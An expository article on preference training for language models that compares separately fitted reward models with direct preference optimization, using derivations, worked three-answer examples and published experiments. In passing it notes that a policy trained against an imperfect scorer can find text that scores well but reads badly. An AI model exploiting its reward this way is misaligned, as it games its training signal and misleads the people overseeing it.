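# Explicit Reward Models in Preference Training: Safety Asset or Unnecessary Intermediate Estimate

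## Two ways to train on preferences, and where the reward sits in each

Preference training comes late in the development of a language model. Developers first train the model to predict what comes next in a large body of text, and then usually train it on written examples of good answers. After that, they show people or another model two answers to the same prompt, record which one the judge prefers, and use these comparisons to adjust the model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in a statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that qualities such as politeness or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer to copy, and that people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

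Developers can use the comparisons in two ways. In the staged pipeline, often called two-stage RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), they fit a separate reward model to score answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. In a direct method, they train the language model on the comparisons without building a separate reward model. Some researchers regard the reward model as an unnecessary estimate on the way to a trained language model, while others regard it as a safeguard because people can inspect it, attack it to find weaknesses, and reuse it.

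### Preference data and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference record contains a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer, but the record doesn't show why or by how much.

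The policy, written π(y|x), is the language model being trained. For each prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible answer y. The reference policy, π_ref, is the same model before preference training.

To get from choices to scores, most methods rely on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference:

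P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. This is a strong assumption, because if C beats A 73% of the time and A beats B 73% of the time, C must beat B 88% of the time. The basic version also gives all annotators the same reward function. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call that unreasonable for data pooled across raters, though they keep the assumption for most of their analysis. The logistic curve σ is also a choice, and Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, leaves the curve unknown.

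### The staged pipeline

The scorer is normally a language model with its last layer replaced. Instead of predicting the next word, the new layer returns one number for a prompt and answer together. Suppose that the network turns the pair into a list of features φ(x, y), which has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and that the score is a weighted sum of them. The difference between two scores is then a weighted sum of feature differences, and fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression: the feature differences are the inputs and the annotator's choice is the outcome. In practice developers adjust the whole network along with the final weights. For each record they minimise

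−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

which is about 0.31 when the preferred answer leads by 1 and about 1.31 when it trails by 1. Lambert (2025), whose textbook is also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that developers most commonly make a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

None of this settles how large the reward model should be. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) stress this disparity in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. Swamy and colleagues, however, say the standard practice is to use the same architecture for both, and often the same starting checkpoint and data.

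With the scorer fixed, the second stage trains the policy to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over answers that the policy itself produces. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and β sets the price of parting. The penalty is there because the scorer is only an estimate. Far from the answers on which developers fitted it, a policy can find text that scores well and reads badly.

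A language model generates text by choosing one token after another, and gradients do not pass through those choices. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, classically an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, the training code subtracts the penalty, and PPO updates the policy in small steps. This second stage takes a lot of compute because it requires fresh answers throughout training and, in the usual form, another network that predicts expected reward.

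### From the best policy to the DPO loss

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt, and let the policy be any probability distribution over answers at all. Dividing the objective by β does not move its maximum, and leaves the average under π of

r(x, y)/β − log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The two terms combine into minus the logarithm of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). That denominator does not sum to one over the answers, so call its sum Z(x) and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

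π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The expression is now log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_r). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π_r, the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

Researchers knew this formula well before 2023 and had trouble using it, since Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. What Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did was to run it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

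r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Replacing the unknown best policy with the policy under training leaves a loss that contains no separate reward:

−log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) )

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same loss as the reward model in the first stage, but replaces the score with the log ratio β log(π/π_ref), which is the implicit reward. Training needs a fixed set of pairs and no sampling.

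Each gradient step raises the log probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight equal to the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected answer would be preferred. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has weight one half. Pairs get little weight once the preferred answer's implicit reward is much higher than the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without the weight and found that it could make the model degenerate.

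The derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution. In practice, a network may be unable to represent π_r, a reward model may be unable to represent the true reward, and datasets are finite. So although the algebra shows that the two routes have the same target, they may miss it by different amounts.

### Three answers worked through

Take a prompt with only three possible answers, and set β to 1.

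| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Best policy | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.433 | −0.143 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.096 | −1.143 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.471 | 0.857 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 3.137, and dividing each entry by Z gives the best policy. Average reward rises from 0.9 under the reference policy to about 1.375, with a KL penalty of 0.232, for a net value of 1.143. A policy that always gave answer C would get the full reward of 2 but a KL penalty of 1.609. Its net value would be 0.391, which is worse than the 0.9 from not training at all. Halving β to 0.5 reduces the penalty for departing from the reference policy, and the best policy's probabilities become about 0.248, 0.020 and 0.732.

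Suppose someone has the two policies but not the rewards. They can still compute the log ratios in the last column, each of which is the reward minus log Z, or 1.143. Because the same amount is subtracted from every reward, the differences between log ratios equal the differences between rewards. A exceeds B by exactly 1, and C exceeds B by exactly 2.

The missing constant can't be recovered from anything in this setting, because preference data determine reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 5 to all three rewards multiplies every entry in the fourth column by the same factor, so the best policy doesn't change. Neither do the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. They prove that, under mild assumptions, each set of equivalent functions contains one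 of the form β log(π/π_ref). In principle, then, a reward written as a log ratio can express any pattern of preferences that an explicit Bradley-Terry reward can.

The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and this affects explicit reward models just as much. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another does not mean the first answer is better, because the training pairs compare answers to the same prompt and so don't determine the offset between prompts. Developers often shift the scores to average zero over the dataset, which is convenient for training but doesn't determine that offset either. An audit that compares raw scores across prompts therefore measures an arbitrary offset along with the quality of the answers.

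A scorer can also be used without training the policy further. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the user receives the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. Drawing two answers from the reference policy above and keeping the better one yields A, B and C with probabilities 0.55, 0.09 and 0.36. With four draws, the probability of C rises to 0.59. Rafailov and colleagues used the method as a strong baseline and found that in dialogue it stopped improving at around 128 samples. Every query requires generating N answers, and a larger N also makes it more likely that the scorer overrates one of them.

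### What counts as an explicit reward in 2026

The classic explicit reward is a scalar model fitted to preference pairs, and the statistical arguments are mostly about this kind of model. Other reward models score parts of an answer. For example, Lambert describes process reward models, which mark each step of a chain of reasoning as correct, neutral or incorrect.

A second kind is a language model that reads the answer and writes a verdict. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) contrasts the scalar model with this approach, in which a strong model is prompted to score an answer or compare two. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes between using AI feedback to label pairs, on which developers then fit a reward model, and using it directly as the reward. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4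 has a generative reward model of this kind for tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

Written rubrics split the judgement into separate criteria. In the set-up that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria. A verifier model answers yes or no to each criterion, and the training code combines the answers into one number, which rises when a response meets the positively weighted criteria and avoids the negatively weighted ones. A person can read the criteria, unlike 4,096 feature weights, but the yes-or-no verdicts still come from a model that can be wrong.

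Finally, the reward can be a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers of the language model Mellum 2 chose this method because every prompt in their training set allowed an unambiguous check. They didn't have to train a separate reward model, whose noise might dominate the gradient. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that somebody must still decide what to reward besides correctness and by how much.

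These kinds of reward can be combined. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores, a global score and code-based checks into a single reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains the judge itself with programmed rewards for valid formatting and for agreeing with the median verdict of several stronger models on each criterion.

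### The rival claims, and three questions to keep apart

The case against the separate scorer is that developers want a good policy, and the reward is only a means to it. Fitting a scorer takes computation and introduces errors that the policy then inherits or exploits. Information theory seems to support this case, because the scorer's information comes only from the comparisons, so training through it can lose information but cannot add any. Swamy and colleagues set out that argument to explain why staged training often wins in practice anyway.

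Defenders of a separate scorer argue that telling good answers from bad may be easier to learn than producing good ones, in which case fitting the score first makes better use of the data. They also argue that a scorer helps with oversight, because people can query it before any policy has trained on it. They can compare its scores with their own judgement, search for bad answers that it rates highly, repair it, and use it to train or check other models. Interest in this kind of oversight predates DPO. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learned rewards as a research programme and included ways to establish trust in the resulting agent.

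Both sides could be right, since an explicit reward can be useful to have even if estimating it is wasteful. But the evidence is hard to interpret because comparisons of "RLHF" with "DPO" usually change several things at once.

One difference between the two methods is whether the reward is explicit or implicit. A policy trained with DPO still has an implicit reward, which anyone with both that policy and the reference policy can compute for a given answer. Whether people can usefully audit this reward is disputed. DPO does not produce a scorer separate from the policy.

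Whether the data are offline or online is a separate question from where the reward sits. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs and PPO uses fresh answers, so comparing them tests the data as much as the reward. Swamy and colleagues used the DPO loss for both their offline and online runs, so that a difference in optimiser could not explain the results. Shi and colleagues define an online DPO that keeps the implicit reward and draws new pairs from a distribution that may follow the changing policy. The new pairs need labels, which often come from an explicit reward model, so training with the DPO loss can still involve a separate scorer. Even offline DPO may use pairs that a model labelled. The judgements in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, come from AI, and Rafailov and colleagues used a classifier to label the pairs in their own sentiment experiment.

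The remaining distinction is between learned and programmed rewards. The objection that a scorer is a needless estimate applies only to scores fitted to preferences. A program that runs unit tests estimates nothing from the comparisons and can supply information they don't contain. For the same reason, success with programmed rewards in mathematics is weak evidence for fitting a reward model to human taste. Developers can also use different methods at different stages of training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) records that the Instruct version of Olmo 3, an openly documented model family, goes through supervised training, then DPO, which uses an implicit reward for preferences, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses an explicit reward for answers that a program can check.

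## The argument that a reward model can only lose information

When researchers compared preference training with and without a reward model, training with one worked better. The case for skipping it starts from a rule of thumb for working with limited data. In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik (2000) advises readers to "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". On this advice, a developer who wants a policy should fit it directly, without first fitting a reward model. The argument that a reward model can only lose information from the comparisons also seems to support skipping it.

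### Solving a more general problem than necessary

Vapnik illustrates the principle with the task of telling two groups of points apart, where each group has a normal distribution in n dimensions. The long route is to estimate each group's mean and n-by-n covariance matrix, then use them to derive a curved boundary with n(n + 3)/2 coefficients. The formula uses the inverses of the covariance matrices, so the estimates have to be very accurate. In 256 dimensions, the size of a problem he solves later in the book, the curved boundary has 33,152 coefficients. A straight boundary needs about 256, and he notes that practitioners usually choose one even when they know the best boundary is curved.

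A reward model, like the estimated distributions in the sorting task, is an intermediate step, but it is more tightly linked to the final result. Many different pairs of distributions lead to the same boundary, so estimating them uses data on details that don't affect the result. For a given β and reference policy, however, the reward and the policy each determine the other, up to a constant for each prompt. The reward is more general only in that developers can reuse it with a different β or reference policy. The principle therefore gives direct training less support than it first seems to. The popularity of straight boundaries even suggests an argument for explicit reward models, because with little data, a search restricted to simple answers can do better than a search through a larger set that contains the right one.

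### The data-processing inequality

The argument from information theory doesn't depend on which problem is more general. Write θ for what the annotators really prefer, D for the recorded comparisons, r̂ for the reward model fitted to them and π̂ for the policy trained against r̂. Let I(θ; D) be the mutual information between θ and D, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the staged pipeline, developers compute r̂ from D and π̂ from r̂. The data-processing inequality then gives

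I(θ; π̂) ≤ I(θ; r̂) ≤ I(θ; D)

Each step can lose information about θ and none can add any. The pretrained model also carries information about what people like, but both routes start from that model.

The new answers that the policy writes during training add no information about human preferences, because the reward model ranks them and no person has judged them. Swamy and colleagues describe the resulting labels as imputed, since the reward model extrapolates them from the same comparisons that a direct method would use. Writing text also doesn't reveal anything about a real environment, as moving a robot would. A developer with unlimited computing power could work out the best policy for a given reward model without sampling any answers, by calculating backwards from the end of every possible answer.

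All of this is correct, but it doesn't rank the two methods. DPO also computes its policy from D, so the same upper bound applies to both: I(θ; π_DPO) ≤ I(θ; D). The inequality doesn't determine how far each method falls below that bound. The case against the reward model therefore also needs the premise that direct training keeps at least as much of the information in the comparisons as staged training does.

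### When both routes reach the same policy

Swamy and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions the two routes do equally well. Any policy can serve as a scorer if the score of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, which is the log probability of the whole answer. Let Π be the set of policies that the network can represent, R(Π) the set of scorers obtained from them in this way, and R the set of available explicit reward models. Their first theorem makes three assumptions:

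- R and R(Π) contain exactly the same functions.
- Training finds the exact optimum at each stage.
- There is no reference policy. In its place, the second stage rewards entropy, meaning that it favours policies that spread their probability widely.

Then the staged pipeline and direct maximum likelihood return the same set of policies.

The proof relies on maximum likelihood giving the same answer however the candidates are written down. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten, the best-fitting probability of heads is 0.7 and the best-fitting odds are 7 to 3, which describe the same coin. The first stage of the pipeline searches R for the scorer that makes the recorded choices most probable, and the direct method searches R(Π) by the same criterion. Since the two sets are equal, both searches find the same scorer, and the fitted reward r̂(y) equals log π̂(y), where π̂ is now the policy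 that the direct method finds. The second stage looks for the policy closest in KL divergence to exp(r̂(y))/Z. This target is π̂(y) itself, because exp(log π̂(y)) equals π̂(y), which already sums to one. Since π̂ also belongs to Π, reinforcement learning can only return the policy that direct training found.

A second theorem extends the result to DPO with a reference policy. It also assumes that Π contains both the distribution that maximises the DPO likelihood and the one that maximises the plain likelihood, each taken over all possible policies. The network can then still represent the product of a fitted distribution and the reference policy. If the classes are unmatched, the equality does not hold in general.

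Neither theorem requires the comparisons to be numerous or representative, and neither implies that the resulting policy is good. If the annotators' choices are misleading, they distort the results of both routes in the same way.

### A controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues tested whether the equality holds in practice by training models to summarise Reddit posts. They used Pythia, a family of openly released language models, at 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They first gave the models supervised training on about 117,000 examples, then used about 92,900 human comparisons for both routes. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy, which comes close to meeting the theorem's condition of matching classes.

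The offline runs were ordinary DPO. For the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new preference pair. The researchers then trained on those pairs with the same DPO loss and settings. They drew all the summaries in one batch before training instead of sampling continuously, so "online" here means that the summaries came from the policy itself. GPT-4o compared the finished models' summaries of 600 test posts with summaries written by people. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won, across three training seeds.

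| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO on the supervised model's answers | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO on the offline DPO model's answers | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online training from the supervised model took as many gradient steps as one pass of offline DPO and beat it by about six points at both sizes. With 600 posts, each win rate has a sampling error of about two points, so a six-point gap is hard to attribute to chance, though differences of one or two points mean little. The last row combines two stages of training, so it should be compared with two passes of DPO. That comparison is a little less clean because the second stage also uses the offline DPO model as its new reference policy, which lets the model move further from where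 it began.

A weak baseline doesn't explain the result. In an earlier version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues say they tuned offline DPO at length and got much higher scores from it than previous work had. To check that the online models weren't merely exploiting the preferences of GPT-4o, the judge, they also computed the objective that both routes are supposed to optimise, which combines the fit to the human comparisons with the KL penalty. A round of online training improved the offline DPO model on that measure too.

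### Explanations that fell short

Swamy and colleagues then consider five possible explanations. The simplest is that answers from the model itself are inherently more useful to train on. They reject it by arguing that the labels on those answers contain no new human judgements. This is their least convincing rejection, because the data-processing inequality limits how much information there is but doesn't show how well training uses it.

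Another possibility is that offline training fails to keep the policy near the reference policy. The KL penalty is an average over answers that the policy writes, but offline DPO uses only a fixed set of pairs. If those pairs don't cover some region of possible answers, the policy can drift into it unchecked. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it accounts for all of it. Earlier studies had added an explicit KL penalty to DPO and still found that online methods did better. SimPO, a direct method with no reference policy, performs well on several benchmarks. In their experiments, the offline and online runs used the same form of regularisation.

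Perhaps, instead, the online problem is easier to optimise. The loss function was the same in both cases, so they tested a subtler version of this idea. Redundant model-labelled pairs might help a training algorithm, just as filling in more squares of a Sudoku can make it easier to solve even when the original clues already determine the solution. If so, adding more pairs should help more. They added the posts from the supervised training set, which nearly tripled the number of prompts, and had the reward model label answers to those as well. The win rate rose from 56.1 to 56.6 for the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 for the larger, well within the noise.

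The fourth explanation is that reward models benefit more than policies do from varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many models. To remove that variety, the researchers built a new dataset in which the supervised model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o picked the winner. Offline DPO reached 56.8, online training on the supervised model's answers 58.8, and online training on the offline DPO model's answers 65.2. They conclude that variety can't be the reason, since the last score is still far above offline DPO's.

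The middle figure is a lead of 2.0 points, compared with 6.4 for the same comparison in the main experiment. They call this unsurprising, since the online run only relabels the kind of answers the offline run already had. But the smaller lead suggests that much of the original one came from training on the model's own answers, an explanation they had rejected by argument. GPT-4o was both labeller and judge in this experiment, which also helps offline DPO, so the result isn't conclusive. The large gain came when the reward model labelled an improved policy's answers, which no one had compared. A separate scorer is useful there because it can score answers that were not in the data.

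Finally, explicit reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues compared three scorers built on the same network: one that scores the whole answer, one that adds up token log probabilities, and the implicit reward from DPO. They measured validation likelihood, which reflects how much probability a scorer assigns to people's choices on held-out pairs. At 1.4 billion parameters, it was 0.593 for the whole-answer scorer, 0.567 for the token-wise scorer and 0.526 for DPO. At 2.8 billion, it was 0.610, 0.598 and 0.545, in the same order.

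A scorer can rank every pair correctly and still get a low likelihood if its scores are too close together, and β affects how close they are. So the researchers also used each scorer for best-of-N sampling, where only the ranking matters. As N approached 25, the scorers came out in the same order as they had on likelihood, so the whole-answer scorer had learned a better ranking and not just more widely spaced scores. This agrees with the idea that explicit reward models generalise better. But the held-out pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, so unfamiliar answers can't explain the difference. Something else made the whole-answer scorer easier to learn.

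### The generation-verification gap

Swamy and colleagues prefer the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. For many problems, checking a proposed solution seems far easier than finding one, and the conjecture that P ≠ NP implies that such problems exist. When a task has this generation-verification gap, a simple function can score answers well, but the policy that produces high-scoring answers is complicated. Simple functions usually take less data to learn.

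One objection is that if R and R(Π) contain the same functions, both methods have equally many candidates to choose from, so standard theory predicts that they need equally much data. The researchers reply that neural network training tends to find simple functions first, even in networks much larger than the task requires. In effect, the first stage of the pipeline searches only a subset R_sim of simple reward models, and the second stage returns a policy that is optimal for one of them, while the direct method has to search all of Π. A further theorem shows that if the network can represent the best policy for every reward in R_sim, the staged pipeline gives the same result as maximum likelihood over only those policies. The reward model therefore restricts the search, and the researchers know of no other practical way to impose this restriction.

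The two sets can match and still differ in difficulty because a policy has to choose tokens one at a time. For a partly written answer s and a possible next token a, define

Q(s, a) = log Σ exp(r(y)), summed over every complete answer y that begins with s followed by a

Under the entropy-regularised objective, the best policy picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). Its probabilities for the first word of a summary must therefore already reflect the rewards of all the summaries that could follow from that word, whereas a scorer only has to judge the finished text. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. One can learn what counts as a good path from examples in which paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall are preferred to other paths, but walking the maze requires knowing the best direction at every junction. Reading a reward off a policy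 takes only a logarithm, but getting a policy from a reward means solving a planning problem. When DPO fits its implicit reward, it directly fits the policy, which is the more complicated of the two.

To support the claim that scoring summaries is simple, they varied the size of the reward model in best-of-N sampling. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger reward model did not visibly help a small policy. Larger policies, however, wrote better summaries. So a small network is enough to rank these summaries, but the experiment is weaker evidence about how hard it is to learn to write from preferences, because a larger pretrained model writes better even without preference data.

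### Cases where the advantage should vanish

If this explanation is right, the reward model should stop helping when scoring is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In one, the model had to summarise each post in two words, which takes hardly any planning, so a good scorer is almost a good policy. GPT-4o wrote and judged the training pairs. Offline DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and another round of online training raised it only to 23.2%.

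In the other case, they made the reward more complicated by ranking summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a summary's wording appears, in the same order, in a human-written reference summary. They did not give the model the reference. To score summaries correctly, a reward model would have to encode the reference summary for every post, and with that information, writing the ideal summary would be trivial. Online training again brought no benefit. The ROUGE-L score went from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358.

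Both results fit the hypothesis, but they could also fit other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed set of pairs covers more of the possibilities. If poor coverage causes the gap, the gap should therefore also be smaller for two-word summaries. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model lacked information it needed to judge the summaries, and labels from a poor reward model shouldn't help under any explanation. The offline pairs in that experiment also came from the supervised model itself, which removes another of the usual differences between the two methods.

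A third test, in an earlier version of the paper, varies the amount of data. With unlimited comparisons, direct training would learn the right policy everywhere, and the reward model's advantage should disappear. But when Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and larger fractions of the dataset, the online runs stayed 10 to 12 points ahead at every size, a wider gap than in the later version's main comparison. They argue that this is consistent with their account if summarisation needs far more data than anyone has collected. They may be right, but then the test couldn't have counted against their account. They present the generation-verification gap as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, and predict that the reward model's advantage will be larger on tasks that need longer planning, such as extended conversations and work by AI agents.

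### A challenge to the explanation

Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that implicit rewards often generalise worse than explicit ones, including on data like the training data, but they disagree about why. For tasks with definite right answers, they call a scorer a verifier if it scores every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by some margin δ. They prove that an implicit reward can be a verifier even when its policy is at most a constant factor more likely than the reference policy to produce a correct answer.

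For example, suppose the reference policy answers a hard question correctly one time in a million, β is 1 and the required margin is 2. A policy that makes each correct answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, relative to the incorrect ones, scores every correct answer 2 higher than every incorrect one. That makes it a perfect verifier, but it still generates a correct answer only about seven times in a million.

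So a model can learn to verify through an implicit reward without learning to generate. Razin and colleagues also trained both kinds of reward model, starting from Pythia-1B, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once. These are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. Based on the theorem and this experiment, they reject the claim that implicit rewards struggle because generation is harder than verification. They argue instead that implicit rewards rely more on superficial cues from individual tokens.

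This undermines one part of Swamy and colleagues' account, the claim that the token-wise scorer fitted held-out choices less well because it had to learn a whole generator. It doesn't undermine their finding that a reward model improved the policy without new human data, and may even help explain it, since a policy whose implicit reward ranks answers correctly can still be bad at writing them.

The two groups disagree about why explicit reward models learn better, but both sets of results count against the assumption that direct training gets as much out of the comparisons as staged training does. The comparisons do limit what either method can learn, and labels from a reward model contain no new human judgements. But the equality theorem supports the assumption only if training always finds the best-fitting function, however the network represents it. Real training uses limited data and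 finds some functions more easily than others, so rewriting a reward as a policy can change what the model learns even though it leaves the ideal solution unchanged.

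## When the reward or the policy cannot be fitted exactly

The matched-class theorem applies when both routes search the same set of functions. In practice the two sets usually differ, and either may leave out the function that training is meant to find, a problem statisticians call misspecification. More data then leads the method to the best approximation in its set, but which approximation is best depends on how the method measures error. The staged pipeline can be misspecified in both the reward model and the policy, whereas a direct method fits only a policy.

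Shi and colleagues work out which route yields the better policy when comparisons are unlimited and training always finds the optimum. They judge a policy by its net value, which is its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Can the reward model match the true reward? | Can the network represent the best policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Yes | No | Staged pipeline at least as good |
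| No | Yes | DPO at least as good |
| No | No | Tie if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

The tie in the top row follows from the algebra behind DPO, but the other rows need an example.

### Three answers and one missing distinction

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A and B each have a reward of 1, and C has a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, and β is 0.1. The best possible policy splits nearly all its probability between A and B and has a net value of 0.959.

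Shi and colleagues give each answer a list of features and place the features of C, the bad answer, exactly halfway between those of A and B, the two good ones. Any model that scores answers by a weighted sum of these features must score C halfway between A and B, so it can't score both good answers above C.

Suppose the policy has this limitation. It then has one adjustable number, x, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^(x/2), e^(−x/2) and 1. Annotators split evenly between A and B, and prefer each to C 73% of the time. If DPO raises x, the policy fits the choices of A over C better and the choices of B over C worse. The best compromise is x = 0, so DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged, with a net value of 0.667.

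The staged pipeline, with a reward model that can represent any scores, learns the true rewards and then searches for the x with the highest net value, which is about 20 (or −20, by symmetry). At that x, the policy nearly always gives one good answer and almost never the other. Its net value is 0.890, below 0.959 because dropping a good answer increases the KL penalty, but no policy of this form does better.

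The staged pipeline does better here because, once it has the true reward, reinforcement learning maximises the quantity that defines success. DPO instead selects the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the annotators' choices. Both methods reach the same policy if the network can represent the ideal one. Otherwise, the policy that best predicts choices may not be the most valuable one the network can represent.

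Online DPO can at most equal the staged pipeline here, since the pipeline already finds the best policy that the network can represent. Shi and colleagues construct a case where the fresh data doesn't help at all. They raise the reward of the good answers to 12, set β to 1 and limit x to between −4 and 4. They sample new pairs with PILAF, a scheme designed to bring the online DPO objective closer to true net value. Online and offline DPO both stay at the reference policy, with a net value of 8, while the staged pipeline reaches about 9.9. New pairs change how much weight each comparison gets, but the policy still can't rank both good answers above C.

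If the limitation applies to the reward model instead, and the policy can be any distribution, the reward model has the same problem DPO had before. Its best fit gives all three answers the same score. Changing the policy then can't increase the reward, so reinforcement learning leaves it at the reference, for a net value of 0.667. DPO fits the choices exactly and reaches 0.959. In this case, the complaint that a reward model can only lose information is right.

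### When both are too small

If the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, offline DPO and the staged pipeline settle on the same wrong reward and therefore the same policy. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO can outperform both. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0 for A, B and C, and the same limits on x as before, offline DPO and the staged pipeline each reach a net value of about 15.6, while online DPO reaches about 20.3. The offline fit gives A too little probability because this improves its predictions of the choices of B over C. As online DPO shifts the policy towards A, the policy samples fewer pairs of B and C, so those choices limit the shift less.

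That comparison isn't quite fair, because online DPO receives new labels that reflect the true preferences, while the staged pipeline keeps a reward model fitted to the old labels. A developer who could pay for the new labels could also use them to refit the reward model. So the example is evidence for collecting new labels, but little evidence for or against having a separate reward model.

If the two sets of rewards differ, either the staged pipeline or DPO can produce the better policy, sometimes for odd reasons. In one construction, the only available reward model scores A at 0.1, B at −0.1 and C at 0. These scores are wrong and predict the annotators' choices less well than giving every answer the same score. But they happen to push the policy away from B and C and towards A, so the staged pipeline reaches a net value of 0.729. DPO can express the constant score, which fits better, so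 it learns that instead and stays at 0.667.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the method with the better reward, explicit or implicit, ends up with the better policy. Their example shows that "better" can't mean a better fit to preferences. A developer who compares two misspecified rewards by how well they predict people's choices could therefore pick the one that trains the worse policy.

The constructions also give little indication of how large the differences would be in practice. In one, a richer reward model makes the staged pipeline do worse than DPO, because the pipeline overestimates the good answers' reward and pushes the policy too far. The loss in net value is about 0.000005, which is enough to disprove a general ranking but too small to be a reason for choosing a training method.

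### How the choice of pairs can reverse DPO's result

In the examples so far, DPO at worst fails to improve the policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that it can also make the policy worse. The paper proves that DPO picks, from all the implicit rewards the policy can express, the one whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by a KL divergence that weights each pair of answers by how often it appears in the dataset. If the policy can express the true reward, the weights make no difference. Otherwise, they determine which preferences DPO fits at the expense of others.

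Their example again has three answers and a policy with one adjustable number. The rewards are 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, and the reference policy gives the answers equal probabilities. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. A wins 73% of these, so DPO raises A's implicit reward to 1 above C's, and this policy can only do that by also lowering B's to 1 below C's. With β set to 1, the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. If most pairs had compared A with B, DPO would have raised the average reward.

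Scarce data, noisy labels and poor coverage do not cause this failure, since the reference policy gives every answer a one-in-three chance. A staged pipeline that had learned the three rewards accurately would have raised the average reward. In a real dataset, though, a shortage of comparisons involving B would also leave the reward model with a poor estimate of B's reward. The advantage of a flexible reward model is that, as data accumulate, its estimates stop depending on the relative frequency of each pair.

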